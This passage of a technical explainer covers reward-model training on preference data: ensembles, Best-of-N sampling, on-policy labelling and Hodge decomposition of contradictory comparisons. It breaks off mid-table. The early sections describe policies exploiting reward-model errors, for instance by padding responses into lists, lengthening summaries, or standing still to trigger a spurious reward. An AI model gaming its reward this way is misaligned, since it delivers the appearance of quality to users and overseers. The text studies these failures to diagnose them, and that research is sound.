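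The guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong. The number of labels it requires includes the factor (6/τ)·exp(2/τ + 1), which is about 120 at τ = 1, the value in the paper's simulations, but about 79 billion at τ = 0.1. Fewer labels might be enough in practice, since the proof doesn't show that this many are necessary. The theorem also multiplies this factor by a coverage coefficient, which assumes that the two responses in each labelled pair are drawn independently. The four-response example doesn't meet that condition, because A appears only with B.

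Best-of-N sampling has a related problem. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that for any selection method there are cases where the loss is at least a quarter of the square root of the product of coverage and the reward model's average squared error. Coverage here is how many times likelier a response is under a target policy than under the starting model, averaged over the target policy's responses.

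Suppose the target policy always gives a response that the starting model produces once in a thousand samples. The coverage figure is then 1,000, where a higher value means poorer coverage. Even if the average squared error is only 0.01, the unavoidable loss can be 0.79 points. An error of about 3 points on such a rare response adds only 0.01 to the average, so a test on ordinary samples would barely show it.

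Drawing more samples increases the chance of finding a response that exploits a rare error in the reward model. On a set of grade-school math problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples, N, increased, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Accuracy did not decline with their pessimistic alternative, which gives no extra preference to scores beyond a set point.

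### Reward models that agree on the labels and disagree elsewhere

If labels leave a reward underdetermined, training several reward models on the same labels should produce different rewards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with language models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. At each size, they pretrained five models that differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task.

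The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new pairs from the same source. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time. At all three sizes, models from other pretraining seeds also gave the chosen responses much lower scores than the model that chose them did.

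Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement among the reward models, especially when the penalty was weak. Their rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further as the policy moved away from the responses in the preference data.

Combining reward models helped. Optimizing for the average score of five reward models with different pretraining seeds produced summaries that a larger reward model scored above the starting model's 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with five models that shared a pretraining seed and averaged 85.3% with a single model.

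Some ways of combining scores need an extra step because of the free constant for each prompt. Under averaging, these constants only shift the result. Under taking the minimum, a member that scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do will always supply the result, even if it ranks the responses the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

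### What ensembles miss

Disagreement about a response's score among models trained on the same labels is good evidence that the labels and training method together didn't determine that score. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the labels did. In the earlier example where length and accuracy always move together, a thousand models that all start with both weights at zero would give a short, accurate response the same score, even though the labels don't determine it. The spread within an ensemble depends on how its members were made to differ, so a small spread may only mean that they were set up alike.

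Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that the reward models in an ensemble shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training on an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. In each case, the reward models favored the same pattern, so averaging their scores did not remove it.

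Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on a large enough ensemble approaches training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but that shared errors remain. At τ = 0.1, an error of 0.5 in a score gap multiplies the policy's odds by 148. Averaging five members reduces the typical factor to about 9 if their errors are independent and typically that large, but leaves it at 148 if all five make the same error.

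Later methods reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including training separate output layers on a shared network, adding small sets of parameters, and averaging the parameters of several reward models. Sharing a pretrained network avoids repeating pretraining, the step that takes the most compute, but it also removes the variation between pretrained networks, which helped most in the 2023 experiments.

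An evaluator that wasn't trained on the same preference data can reveal errors shared by all the reward models in an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator was trained on that data. When they replaced it with a language model that was not, they found more cases where further training made responses worse.

### When a reward model learns the wrong goal

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies success. In some, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Since the recorded runs mostly end with the agent stopping at the goal, a reward model may learn to reward still water, and a policy can then score highly by standing still anywhere.

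The IMPEC method chooses informative runs and inserts each into a ranked list by asking for comparisons. It then derives preferences from the list, so if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, it adds a preference for X over Z. On a task with lava to avoid, the average return over five random seeds was 17.7 for IMPEC and 8.7 for standard training on random pairs. IMPEC had the higher average on all six tasks, but the difference from standard training was statistically clear on only one.

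For that task, where the goal's usual position was misleading, the researchers compared the graphs that the two methods produced with a budget of 600 comparisons each.

| Property of the comparison graph | IMPEC | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (nodes) | 405 | 538 |
| Compared or derived pairs (edges) | 791 | 594 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| Efficiency of the largest component | 0.19 | 0.11 |

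The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. Efficiency is higher when nodes can be reached from one another by shorter routes. IMPEC's graph is better connected on both measures, although both graphs contain many isolated pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a link between connectivity and performance.

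IMPEC's other results give some reason to doubt that the extra edges explain most of the improvement. A derived preference adds an edge but no new human judgement. In a test with 25 seeds, IMPEC failed twice with derived preferences and three times without them, while standard training failed six times. These counts are too small to separate the effects, but most of the drop in failures occurred without derived preferences. The choice of runs also changes which features vary between them, and the graph statistics don't capture that.

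Adding more random pairs eventually made standard training more consistent. It still failed on some seeds with 900 labels, three times the 300 IMPEC used, but with 1,500 its results varied about as little as IMPEC's. The misleading features did not always accompany success, so a larger sample contained more of the exceptions that distinguish the two.

### Do pretraining and fresh labels solve the problem?

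Pretraining plausibly fills many of the gaps in preference data. A language model already represents much of what makes an answer accurate or polite, so a few labels may be enough to get the reward roughly right. But in an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, changing only the random seed of pretraining changed which responses the reward model scored highest, so pretraining does not always fill the gaps in the same way. Larger reward models might agree more, but agreement would not make them correct, because they can share errors such as scoring lists too highly.

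Collecting new labels during training is a stronger remedy. In on-policy training, developers repeatedly sample responses from the current policy, have them labeled and update the policy. The labels then cover the responses the policy actually gives, including those it learned to give because of a reward error.

Kim and colleagues prove that labelling the current policy's outputs can require far fewer labels than labelling only the starting model's. When each batch is large enough, every update brings the policy closer to the target, which improves the coverage of the next batch. Labelling only the starting model's outputs requires, in the worst case, a number of labels proportional to coverage times 1/ε² for an error of ε. With on-policy labels, coverage multiplies only a term of about ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.1, these factors are 100 and 2.3, ignoring constants. A separate 1/ε² term remains,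 but it doesn't depend on the initial coverage. On-policy training also did better in their experiments on language models.

The first batch still has to be large enough to include good responses, which the starting model may produce very rarely. In the four-response example, a few dozen labels would probably correct the error, since the starting model gives all four responses equally often and four of the six possible pairs link the two groups. But if developers first train the policy on the bad reward in the last row of the first table, A appears only about once in 3.7 million responses. Almost all labels on that policy's outputs would then compare C with D, or C with itself.

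The theorem also assumes that the labeller's choices follow the true reward. Otherwise, as Kim and colleagues note, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences. If an AI judge supplies the fresh labels, it may share a bias with the reward model, such as a bias towards lists, and more rounds would then reinforce it.

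## How is contradiction in preference data measured?

Besides being missing, comparisons can conflict, as in the earlier cycle of C, D and E. We can measure how serious a conflict is by fitting scores to the comparisons as closely as possible and looking at what remains unexplained. Hodge decomposition does this for any comparison graph and also sorts the unexplained part by the kind of loop it occurs in.

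### Preferences as a flow

The technique starts with a number Y_ij for each compared pair, which measures how strongly people prefer item i to item j. Swapping the items changes the sign, so Y_ji = −Y_ij. Mathematicians call this set of numbers an edge flow because it can be pictured as a current along the edges of the comparison graph.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the natural choice for Y_ij is the log-odds that i beats j, such as ln 4 for eight wins in ten labels. When scores explain the data perfectly, Y_ij equals s_i − s_j on every edge. The flow around any loop then sums to zero, because each score on the loop is added once and subtracted once. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, prove the converse: if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all the win probabilities exactly.

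Preferences can be free of cycles and still not fit any single set of scores. For example, suppose A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C only 51% of the time. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, but scores that fit the first two results would put A's odds of beating C at 9,801 to 1. Here, contradiction means that no set of scores fits the preferences, whether the conflict is in their direction or their strength.

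*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008), which brought Hodge decomposition to ranking, builds flows from average differences between ratings, average log-ratios of ratings, and the share of people who prefer i minus the share who prefer j, as well as from log-odds. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (2014) adds flows based on the Thurstone model and on an angular transform. The choice of flow matters more than one might expect, as the experiments below show.

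### Gradient, curl and divergence

The decomposition uses three operations from vector calculus. The gradient turns a list of scores into a flow by taking the difference between the two items' scores on each edge. The curl adds up the flow around a triangle of compared items, so it is zero when the three comparisons are consistent. The divergence adds up an item's margins over everything it was compared with, weighting each margin by w_ij, usually the number of labels for that pair.

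(grad s)_ij = s_i − s_j

(curl Y)_ijk = Y_ij + Y_jk + Y_ki

(div Y)_i = Σ w_ij·Y_ij, summed over the items j compared with i

(Jiang and colleagues define the gradient as s_j − s_i, which reverses some signs but changes nothing else.)

The curl of a gradient is always zero, because (s_i − s_j) + (s_j − s_k) + (s_k − s_i) = 0. Lim (2015), in *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, shows that the whole decomposition follows from this identity and elementary linear algebra. It says that every edge flow splits in exactly one way into three parts:

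Y = gradient part + curl part + harmonic part.

The gradient part is the closest flow that comes from scores. The curl part is a sum of circulations around compared triangles. The harmonic part sums to zero around every compared triangle and has zero divergence at every item, but still circulates around some longer loop.

The three parts are orthogonal, meaning that if we multiply any two of them edge by edge, weight the products and add them up, we get zero.

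1. *Scores against circulations.* Let R be a flow with zero divergence, which means that each item's weighted gains and losses balance. For any scores s, the weighted sum of (s_i − s_j)·R_ij over the edges can be regrouped by item, giving Σ s_i·(div R)_i. Every term is zero. Both the curl part and the harmonic part have zero divergence, so both are orthogonal to the gradient part.
2. *Triangles against longer loops.* A circulation of strength φ around a triangle puts φ/w_ij on each of its edges. Multiplying it by a harmonic flow h and applying the weights gives φ times the curl of h on that triangle, which is zero by definition.

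Because the parts are orthogonal, their weighted squares add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem, so we can calculate each part's share of the squared flow. Jiang and colleagues call the share outside the gradient part the cyclicity ratio, and they use it to judge how reliable the ranking is. The ratio ranges from 0, where scores account for all of the data, to 1, where they account for none of it.

Strang and colleagues use only two parts, scores and cycles, because they see no basic difference between a loop of three items and a longer one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds a similar two-part split into a reward model.

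### The algorithm and its cost

Starting from a set of labels, the calculation has four steps.

1. Build the flow Y and the weights w.
2. Solve L·s = div Y for the scores, where L is the graph Laplacian and the scores average zero. The solution minimises the sum of w_ij·(s_i − s_j − Y_ij)² over the edges.
3. Subtract the fitted gaps from the data to get the residual, R_ij = Y_ij − (s_i − s_j).
4. Find the triangle circulations that together come closest to R, again by least squares. Their sum is the curl part, and whatever they leave over is the harmonic part.

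The residual always has zero divergence, meaning that each item's residuals sum to zero. If an item's residuals had a positive total, raising its score would improve the fit, so the scores would not be the best fit. As before, each component of the graph is fitted separately.

Calculating the scores for n items takes on the order of n³ operations with a standard solver. Separating the curl part from the harmonic part takes far more, because there is one unknown for each triangle and there can be about n³/6 triangles. Jiang and colleagues put the worst case at the order of n⁹ operations. For 100 items, that is roughly a billion billion operations, compared with a million for the scores.

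Real graphs rarely come near the worst case. In *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs*, Hirani, Kalyanaraman and Watts (2010) timed solvers that exploit sparsity on an ordinary laptop. For a random graph with 1,000 items, 49,690 compared pairs and 163,767 triangles, computing the scores took about 5 milliseconds and computing the triangle circulations took about 2 seconds. Anyone who only wants the total amount of contradiction can stop after step 3.

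### A triangle

Suppose people prefer A to B by 2, B to C by 2, and A to C by 1, in log-odds, and every comparison has a weight of 1. The divergence is 2 + 1 = 3 for A, −2 + 2 = 0 for B, and −2 − 1 = −3 for C. When every pair has been compared and all weights are 1, an item's score is its divergence divided by the number of items, so the scores are 1, 0 and −1.

| Pair | Data | Gap between scores | Residual |
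|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The residual of −1 for A over C is a residual of +1 for C over A, so the residuals form a cycle of strength 1 from A to B to C and back to A. The curl also gives this strength, since the fit spreads its total of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 evenly over the three edges. The cycle accounts for 3 of the 9 units of squared flow, so the cyclicity ratio is one third.

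These preferences contain no cycle and clearly rank A above B above C, but their strengths conflict. A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, which on the logistic curve means a score gap of about 2 for each pair. The gap between A and C should then be about 4, and A should beat C 98% of the time, but it does so only 73% of the time. Replacing the logistic curve with another one would not remove the conflict, because in any model where a larger score gap means a higher chance of winning, A must beat C at least as often as it beats B.

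The fitted scores predict that A is preferred to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time, which is the reverse of the pattern in the data.

### A ring of four

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each by 1, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. Each item wins one comparison by 1 and loses another by 1, so every divergence is zero, all four scores are equal, and the residual is the entire flow. The graph contains no triangles, so the curl part is zero and all 4 units of squared flow are harmonic.

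A ring can also contain a real difference in scores. If A is ahead of B by 3, B ahead of C by 1, C ahead of D by 1, and A ahead of D by 1, the flow around the ring adds up to 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4. The fit assigns a quarter of this total, 1, to each edge as harmonic circulation. The remaining flow puts A 2 points above B, C and D, which tie. These scores account for 8 of the 12 units of squared flow.

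If people also compare A with C in the first ring and split evenly, the scores do not change, but the graph now has two triangles, A–B–C and A–C–D. Circulations of strength 1 around each triangle cancel on the shared edge and together reproduce the ring exactly. All 4 units therefore move from the harmonic part to the curl part, although no one's opinion has changed.

A large curl part does not guarantee that the ranking is reliable for items far apart and doubtful for neighbours, although it is commonly read that way. Jiang and colleagues suggest this reading for cases where most of the contradiction is in the curl part, and it can hold. People might disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet almost all prefer the second group. But the curl part is called "local" because it comes from short loops in the comparison graph, and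 a triangle can just as well join the 1st, 50th and 100th items. When every pair has been compared, there is no harmonic part, so a large curl part doesn't show which items are involved. Identifying them requires looking at the individual triangles.

A harmonic part requires a graph with enough edges to form loops but too few triangles to fill them. Hirani and colleagues give the conditions for this in random graphs, correcting an error in how Jiang and colleagues had quoted them. A random graph of 1,000 items almost always allows a harmonic part when the average item has between 1 and about 32 comparisons, and almost never does when it has more than 100. These results hold in the limit of many items, and simulations by Hirani and colleagues show some exceptions at moderate sizes.

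### What the scores have in common with Borda counts

On complete data with equal weights, an item's least-squares score is its average margin over all the items, counting a margin of zero over itself. If each comparison counts as +1 or −1, these scores rank the items exactly as the Borda count does. In that method, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, each voter gives n − 1 points to their first choice among n candidates, n − 2 to their second, and so on. A candidate gets one point for each candidate the voter ranks lower, so its total is its number of pairwise wins across all voters. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe their method as a generalisation of the Borda count to incomplete and unbalanced data.

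It also shares a weakness of the Borda count, which can rank another item above one that wins a majority against every rival. Suppose three judges rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but gets 6 Borda points to B's 7 because the two judges who don't rank it first put it last. If the flow between two items is the share of judges who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second, the scores are 0.13 for A, 0.27 for B and −0.40 for C, and the cyclicity ratio is 31%. Ranking B first is defensible because no judge puts it last, even though a majority prefers A.

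### Counting triangles and reversing arrows

Older measures of contradiction use only the direction of each preference. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed in 1940 to count circular triads, which are triangles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If every pair of n items has one judgement and d_i is item i's wins minus its losses, the number of circular triads is

N = n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8)·Σ d_i².

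The count is quick to calculate because it depends only on how many comparisons each item won, but the formula requires a judgement for every pair.

Another approach is to find the ranking that disagrees with the fewest judgements, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959. The disagreements that remain are a natural measure of contradiction. Finding them is equivalent to finding the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal would leave no cycles, known as a minimum feedback arc set. Both problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the number of items. Jiang and colleagues note that this holds even with four voters.

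In preference data for language models, a computer can often check every possible order of the responses to a single prompt. Nine responses have 362,880 orders, which take moments to check, but twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. Exact search is impractical for a leaderboard of a hundred models, although good approximations exist when most pairs have been compared.

Kemeny's ranking has an advantage over least squares because it always puts an item first if that item has a majority against every rival. In the example with five judges, it puts A first. The two methods can rank items almost completely differently. According to a theorem that Jiang and colleagues cite, the only guarantee is that one method's top item ranks above its bottom item under the other method.

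The measures also give different amounts of contradiction for the same data. The table shows their values for the triangle and the first ring above, and for two cycles from Strang and colleagues, in which each item beats the next with the probability shown. The last column is the square root of the sum of squared residuals.

| Preferences | Circular triads | Arrows to reverse | Size of residual |
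|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle with margins of 2, 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Ring of four without diagonals | No triangles to count | 1 | 2 |
| Cycle of three, each winning 51% | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Cycle of three, each winning 99% | 1 | 1 | 7.96 |

Measures based on direction treat the last two rows alike, even though the 51% cycle is close to indifference. The size of the residual differs between them, but the cyclicity ratio is 1 in both. A high ratio can therefore mean that people have strong cyclic preferences or hardly any preferences, so the size of the residual is worth reporting too.

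When each pair has one judgement, coded as +1 or −1, the triad count and the residual contain the same information. Combining the formula for N with the scores for complete data gives

squared residual = (n − 1)(n − 2)/6 + 8N/n.

The first term remains even when N is zero. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 1, the judgements follow a perfect ranking, but A's margin over C would have to be 2 for the margins to add up. The total squared flow is n(n − 1)/2, so a perfect ranking has a cyclicity ratio of (n − 2)/(3n), which approaches one third as the number of items grows. With this coding, a ratio of 0.3 can occur without any cycles.

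### Tests on films, currencies and web links

Jiang and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. The first, from Netflix, contained ratings of about 17,000 films by 480,000 customers over 74 months. Only 25 films had ratings in every month, and the researchers picked six of these whose average ratings had drifted up or down. This drift makes plain averages misleading, because a film may score higher just because more of its ratings came from months when ratings ran high. The researchers therefore compared two films using only ratings from customers who had rated both in the same month. They built flows in three ways and checked the resulting rankings against scores from an online directory of film reviews. The middle column below shows how many of the 15 pairs each ranking orders differently from the reviews.

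| Ranking based on | Pairs in a different order | Cyclicity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4 | – |
| Differences between ratings | 2 | 0.77 |
| Ratios of ratings | 3 | 1.15 |
| Share preferring one film minus share preferring the other | 3 | 0.30 |

Jiang and colleagues prefer the last ranking because it has the lowest cyclicity ratio, and they note that it matches the reviews better than average ratings do. The evidence for this is weak, because the improvement amounts to one pair of films and the flow from rating differences came closer to the reviews despite its higher ratio of 0.77. A ratio of 1.15 is impossible, since the residual of a least-squares fit can't be larger than the data. At least that figure must be a mistake or come from a different calculation, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the other two.

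The individual triangles were more informative. For each edge of a triangle, the researchers divided the triangle's curl by three times the gap between the two films' scores. An absolute value above 1 means the circulation is larger than the gap. Only two results exceeded 1, at 3.6 and 4.1, and both concerned the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*. The three flows also differ in how they order these films. Their scores in the last ranking are 0.107 and 0.111, so a small contradiction is enough to exceed the gap. Here the test identified two films that were too close to rank reliably.

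The currency data contained no contradiction. The researchers took the exchange rates among seven currencies on one day in November 2007 and used their logarithms as the flow. A nonzero curl would mean that a trader could profit by trading in a loop, such as from dollars to yen to euros and back to dollars. They found no curl, and because the data included every pair of currencies, there could be no harmonic part either. A single value for each currency therefore explained all the rates. The rates came from an online converter, which may well have calculated them from one common set of values, so the result is more informative about the method than about markets.

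The third dataset recorded the web links among 107 British universities. The researchers used it to check their ranking scores, though these checks don't test the measure of contradiction. They compared their ranking with PageRank, Google's method, which ranks sites by how often someone following links at random would visit them. They set the flow between two sites to the logarithm of the ratio of the chances of moving in each direction. Their ranking ordered 7.1% of pairs differently from PageRank when based on single moves and 0.3% when based on two-step moves. The single-move version matched official research-quality scores less closely than PageRank did, ordering 13.6% of pairs differently from those scores, compared with 9.7% for PageRank.

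Researchers have since used the method mostly for judgements of picture and video quality. *On Evaluating Perceptual Quality of Online User-Generated Videos* (2018) reports a total inconsistency of 67% in comparisons of amateur videos, and finds that viewers had more trouble choosing between videos of similar quality. Near-random choices between similar videos would produce a large residual even if no viewer had cyclic preferences, so sampling noise may account for much of the 67%.

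### What goes wrong with log-odds

Least squares on log-odds and maximum likelihood for the Bradley–Terry model give the same scores if some set of scores fits the observed win rates exactly, and different scores otherwise. Maximum likelihood chooses scores so that each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Least squares makes the weighted sum of each item's fitted score gaps equal the weighted sum of its observed log-odds.

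Suppose A beat B in nine of ten labels, while the labels for B against C and for A against C each split five to five. The observed log-odds are ln 9, or 2.20, for A over B and zero for the other two pairs. The table shows the results of maximum likelihood and of least squares with two sets of weights.

| Method | Gap between A and B | Predicted chance that A beats B | Cyclicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
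| Maximum likelihood | 1.15 | 76% | – |
| Least squares, weighted by number of labels | 1.46 | 81% | 33% |
| Least squares, weighted by estimated information | 0.92 | 72% | 58% |

The last row uses the Fisher information from earlier as weights, calculated from the observed win rates. With the same thirty labels, these weights raise the apparent contradiction from a third of the squared flow to more than half. A reported cyclicity ratio therefore means little without the flow and weights used to calculate it.

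Least squares also spreads a single odd result over many pairs. Suppose four items are compared in every pair, A leads B by 4, and all other pairs are even. The fit gives A a score of 1 and B a score of −1, and leaves residuals on five of the six pairs. Jiang and colleagues suggest minimising the sum of absolute residuals instead, which turns the calculation into a linear programme. All four items then tie, and the only residual is on the pair A–B. This method is useful for finding a few mistaken labels, but the division of squares into three parts no longer applies.

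The most serious problem for preference data is that a pair with only one label has infinite log-odds. Strang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no win probability is 0 or 1, but observed shares often are. One can again add a fraction of a win to each side. In a cycle of three pairs with one label each, however, adding a tenth of a win instead of half a win more than doubles the residual, so its size mostly reflects the analyst's choice of fraction.

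The cyclicity ratio does not change in that case, because every flow grows by the same factor, but it still has the problem found with +1 and −1 coding. A ranking of nine responses, like those from InstructGPT's labellers, contains no cycles, yet its cyclicity ratio is 7/27, or 26%, if each preference it implies counts as one win of the same size. The ratio for such data should therefore be compared with 26% instead of zero.

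## When can sparse comparisons reveal a contradiction?

Scores can fail to fit a set of preferences only where the compared pairs form a loop. If people compared A with B and B with C, but nobody compared A with C, there are always scores that fit both results, whatever people think about A and C. A residual of zero may therefore mean that the preferences are consistent, or only that these comparisons could not have revealed an inconsistency.

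### Counting the loops

If the comparisons form a tree, which has no loops, and both items won at least once on every edge, some set of scores will reproduce every observed frequency exactly. This is true even if the labels came from coin tosses. To find the scores, we can give one item a score of 0 and work outwards, setting each new score from the observed log-odds. No edge leads back to an item that already has a score, so no conflict can arise.

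Any further edge joins two items that already have scores. It closes a loop, and the log-odds around that loop must now sum to zero if scores are to fit. The number of independent conditions of this kind is the cycle rank:

cycle rank = edges − nodes + components.

*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) makes the same point about choices from sets of any size. If the graph linking items to choice sets has no cycles, every possible pattern of choices satisfies the model, so testing it is meaningless.

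The NVIDIA dataset has a cycle rank of 40,476 − 80,952 + 40,476 = 0, assuming again that no response appears in two samples. A star also has a cycle rank of zero, although it is one of the most precise designs when the items are evenly matched. Each InstructGPT ranking of nine responses has a cycle rank of 28, but the preferences in a ranking can never be cyclic. Finding out whether a labeller's preferences are cyclic would require collecting each pairwise judgement separately.

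A graph with many loops can still leave its most important edge unchecked. In the earlier example of two complete groups of five joined by a bridge, the cycle rank is 12, but no loop includes the bridge. The labels on the bridge determine how the two groups compare, and no other labels in the data can contradict them.

A reward model with shared features can fit isolated pairs badly, since 40,476 pairs impose far more conditions than 4,096 weights can meet. This poor fit is not evidence of contradictory preferences, because a separate score for each response would fit the same labels perfectly. The features may be missing something that people care about.

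### A cycle with one pair missing

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. If developers collect labels on only two of these pairs, the learned reward fits the observed preference rates perfectly, and its ranking of A, B, and C depends on which pair they left out.

| Pair left out | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | True preference |
|---|---|---|---|
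| C and A | A, B, C | A beats C 69% of the time | 40% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B beats A 69% of the time | 40% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C beats B 69% of the time | 40% |

The predictions come from multiplying the odds along the chain, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. More labels on the same two pairs only make the wrong prediction look more certain. With 1,000 labels on each pair, the estimated reward gap between the first item and the last is 0.81, with a standard error of 0.09, even though people prefer the last item to the first.

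In *HodgeRank on Random Graphs for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, Xu, Huang and colleagues call this the fixed tournament issue, because whoever picks the pairs can pick the winner. They write that whenever the data have a harmonic part, leaving out the right pairs can make any item win. That claim is too strong, since an item that lost every comparison can't come first in a connected graph, but it holds for all three items here.

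Labels on the third pair would reveal the cycle, but a few would not be enough to detect it reliably. The log-odds around the loop sum to 3 × ln 1.5 = 1.22. With m labels on each pair, the standard error of that sum is about 3.5/√m. Detecting the cycle with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level therefore takes about 66 labels per pair, or about 200 in total.

### How much contradiction does noise produce?

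Random variation can look like contradiction. If three items are equally good and each pair has one label, a quarter of datasets will contain a cycle by chance.

For larger graphs, there is a simple formula. Suppose the flow is pure noise, independent and with the same variance on every edge, and the edges have equal weights. Such noise has no preferred direction, so on average it spreads its squared length evenly over all the dimensions of the space of flows. There is one dimension per edge. Scores account for as many of these dimensions as there are nodes minus components, and the residual takes the rest, so

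expected share of noise in the residual = cycle rank / edges.

| Comparison graph on ten items | Edges | Cycle rank | Share of noise in the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path or star | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Ring | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Any connected graph with 12 edges | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Two complete groups joined by one edge | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| Complete graph | 45 | 36 | 80% |

Ten equally good items would therefore have an average cyclicity ratio of about 80% if people compared every pair, and 25% if they compared 12 pairs. Collecting more labels per pair reduces the noise but not this average ratio. In a large connected graph where each item is compared with d others on average, the ratio is about 1 − 2/d.

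This affects how to read published figures such as the 67% inconsistency mentioned earlier, from *On Evaluating Perceptual Quality of Online User-Generated Videos*. If the average video was compared with more than about six others, random answers would have produced a higher figure, so 67% would be a sign that viewers shared an order.

A low inconsistency figure can also be mostly noise. For each of ten videos, Xu and colleagues collected 32 judgements on every pair among 16 versions, and they report an average inconsistency of 16%. With the angular transform they used, the sampling variance on each pair is about 1/32, so noise adds about 105/32 = 3.3 to the squared residual. If the typical majority was around 70%, noise alone would produce the 16%.

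They also used inconsistency to identify careless participants, and two of the ten stood out. These participants had not judged every pair, so a fair comparison would have to account for which pairs each person judged. Someone clicking at random on 20 pairs that connect all 16 videos would average 25% inconsistency, while someone who judged all 120 pairs in perfect agreement with a single ranking would score 29%, because of the problem with +1 and −1 coding described earlier. Xu and colleagues call their example preliminary and leave to future work how the curl and harmonic parts are distributed under different conditions.

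When each pair has many labels, a standard remedy is to weight each edge by its Fisher information. If the labels come from some true set of scores, the weighted squared residual roughly follows a chi-squared distribution whose average is the cycle rank, so a value far above that average is evidence of contradiction. With few labels, one can instead fit the Bradley–Terry model, simulate new labels on the same pairs from the fitted scores, and count how often the simulated residual is at least as large as the real one. In the three-item cycle, a six-to-four split of ten labels on every pair is weak evidence of contradiction, because equally good items would produce a cycle at least that strong more than a quarter of the time.

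### Why triangle checks miss most cycles

A popular shortcut for finding contradictions is to count circular triangles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues describe one version, the transitivity satisfaction rate, which is the share of a person's judged triangles that are not circular. It works when the person has judged every pair, because any longer cycle then implies a circular triangle. In sparse data, most loops contain no triangles to check.

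Suppose there are 1,000 items and people compare about 3,450 random pairs, roughly the number at which a random graph becomes connected. Each possible pair has a 0.69% chance of being compared. There are about 166 million sets of three items, and the chance that all three pairs in a set were compared, forming a triangle, is 0.0069³, so we should expect about 55 triangles. The graph has about 2,450 independent cycles (its cycle rank), so triangles can account for only about 2% of them, and about 95% of the compared pairs are in no triangle.

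The least-squares residual avoids this problem because it covers loops of every length. But splitting it into curl and harmonic parts reveals little in such a graph. Pure noise would put about 71% of its squared flow into the residual, and nearly all of that would be in the harmonic part because the graph has so few triangles.

Checking only the direction of preferences within triangles can miss a cycle, even when triangles fill every loop. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and prefer a fifth response, H, to all four. Nobody has compared A with C or B with D, so each of the four triangles includes H. Because H wins both of its comparisons in each triangle, none is circular, and the satisfaction rate is 100% despite the cycle among the other four responses. This could easily happen if H is an expert's answer and the rest come from a model.

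The curl would detect the contradiction because the margins around the triangles don't all sum to zero. Jiang and colleagues prove that if triangles fill all the loops and the curl is zero on each triangle, some set of scores fits the margins exactly. They note that no such result holds when only the direction of each preference is used.

### When do the longer loops close?

Adding comparisons eventually fills the longer loops with triangles. The densities given earlier for 1,000 items come from *Topology of random clique complexes* (Kahle, 2007), which covers random graphs where each pair of n items has the same probability p of being compared. Unfilled loops almost always exist when p is well above 1/n and well below 1/√n. Within that range, the number of independent unfilled loops approaches the number of edges as n grows. Kahle (2012), in *Sharp vanishing thresholds for cohomology of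 random flag complexes*, later located the point where the last of them disappear. As Ababneh and Kahle (2022), in *Maximal persistence in random clique complexes*, restate it, the threshold is

p = √(1.5 · log n / n).

A rough calculation shows where the 1.5 comes from. An edge is in a triangle only if its two items share a comparison partner, and they have np² shared partners on average. The expected number of edges whose items share no partner is about (n²p/2)·exp(−np²). This number stays large until np² reaches about 1.5·log n, and below that some edges are in loops that no triangle can fill.

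For 1,000 items, the stages are as follows.

| Compared pairs | Partners per item | Compared pairs in no triangle | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
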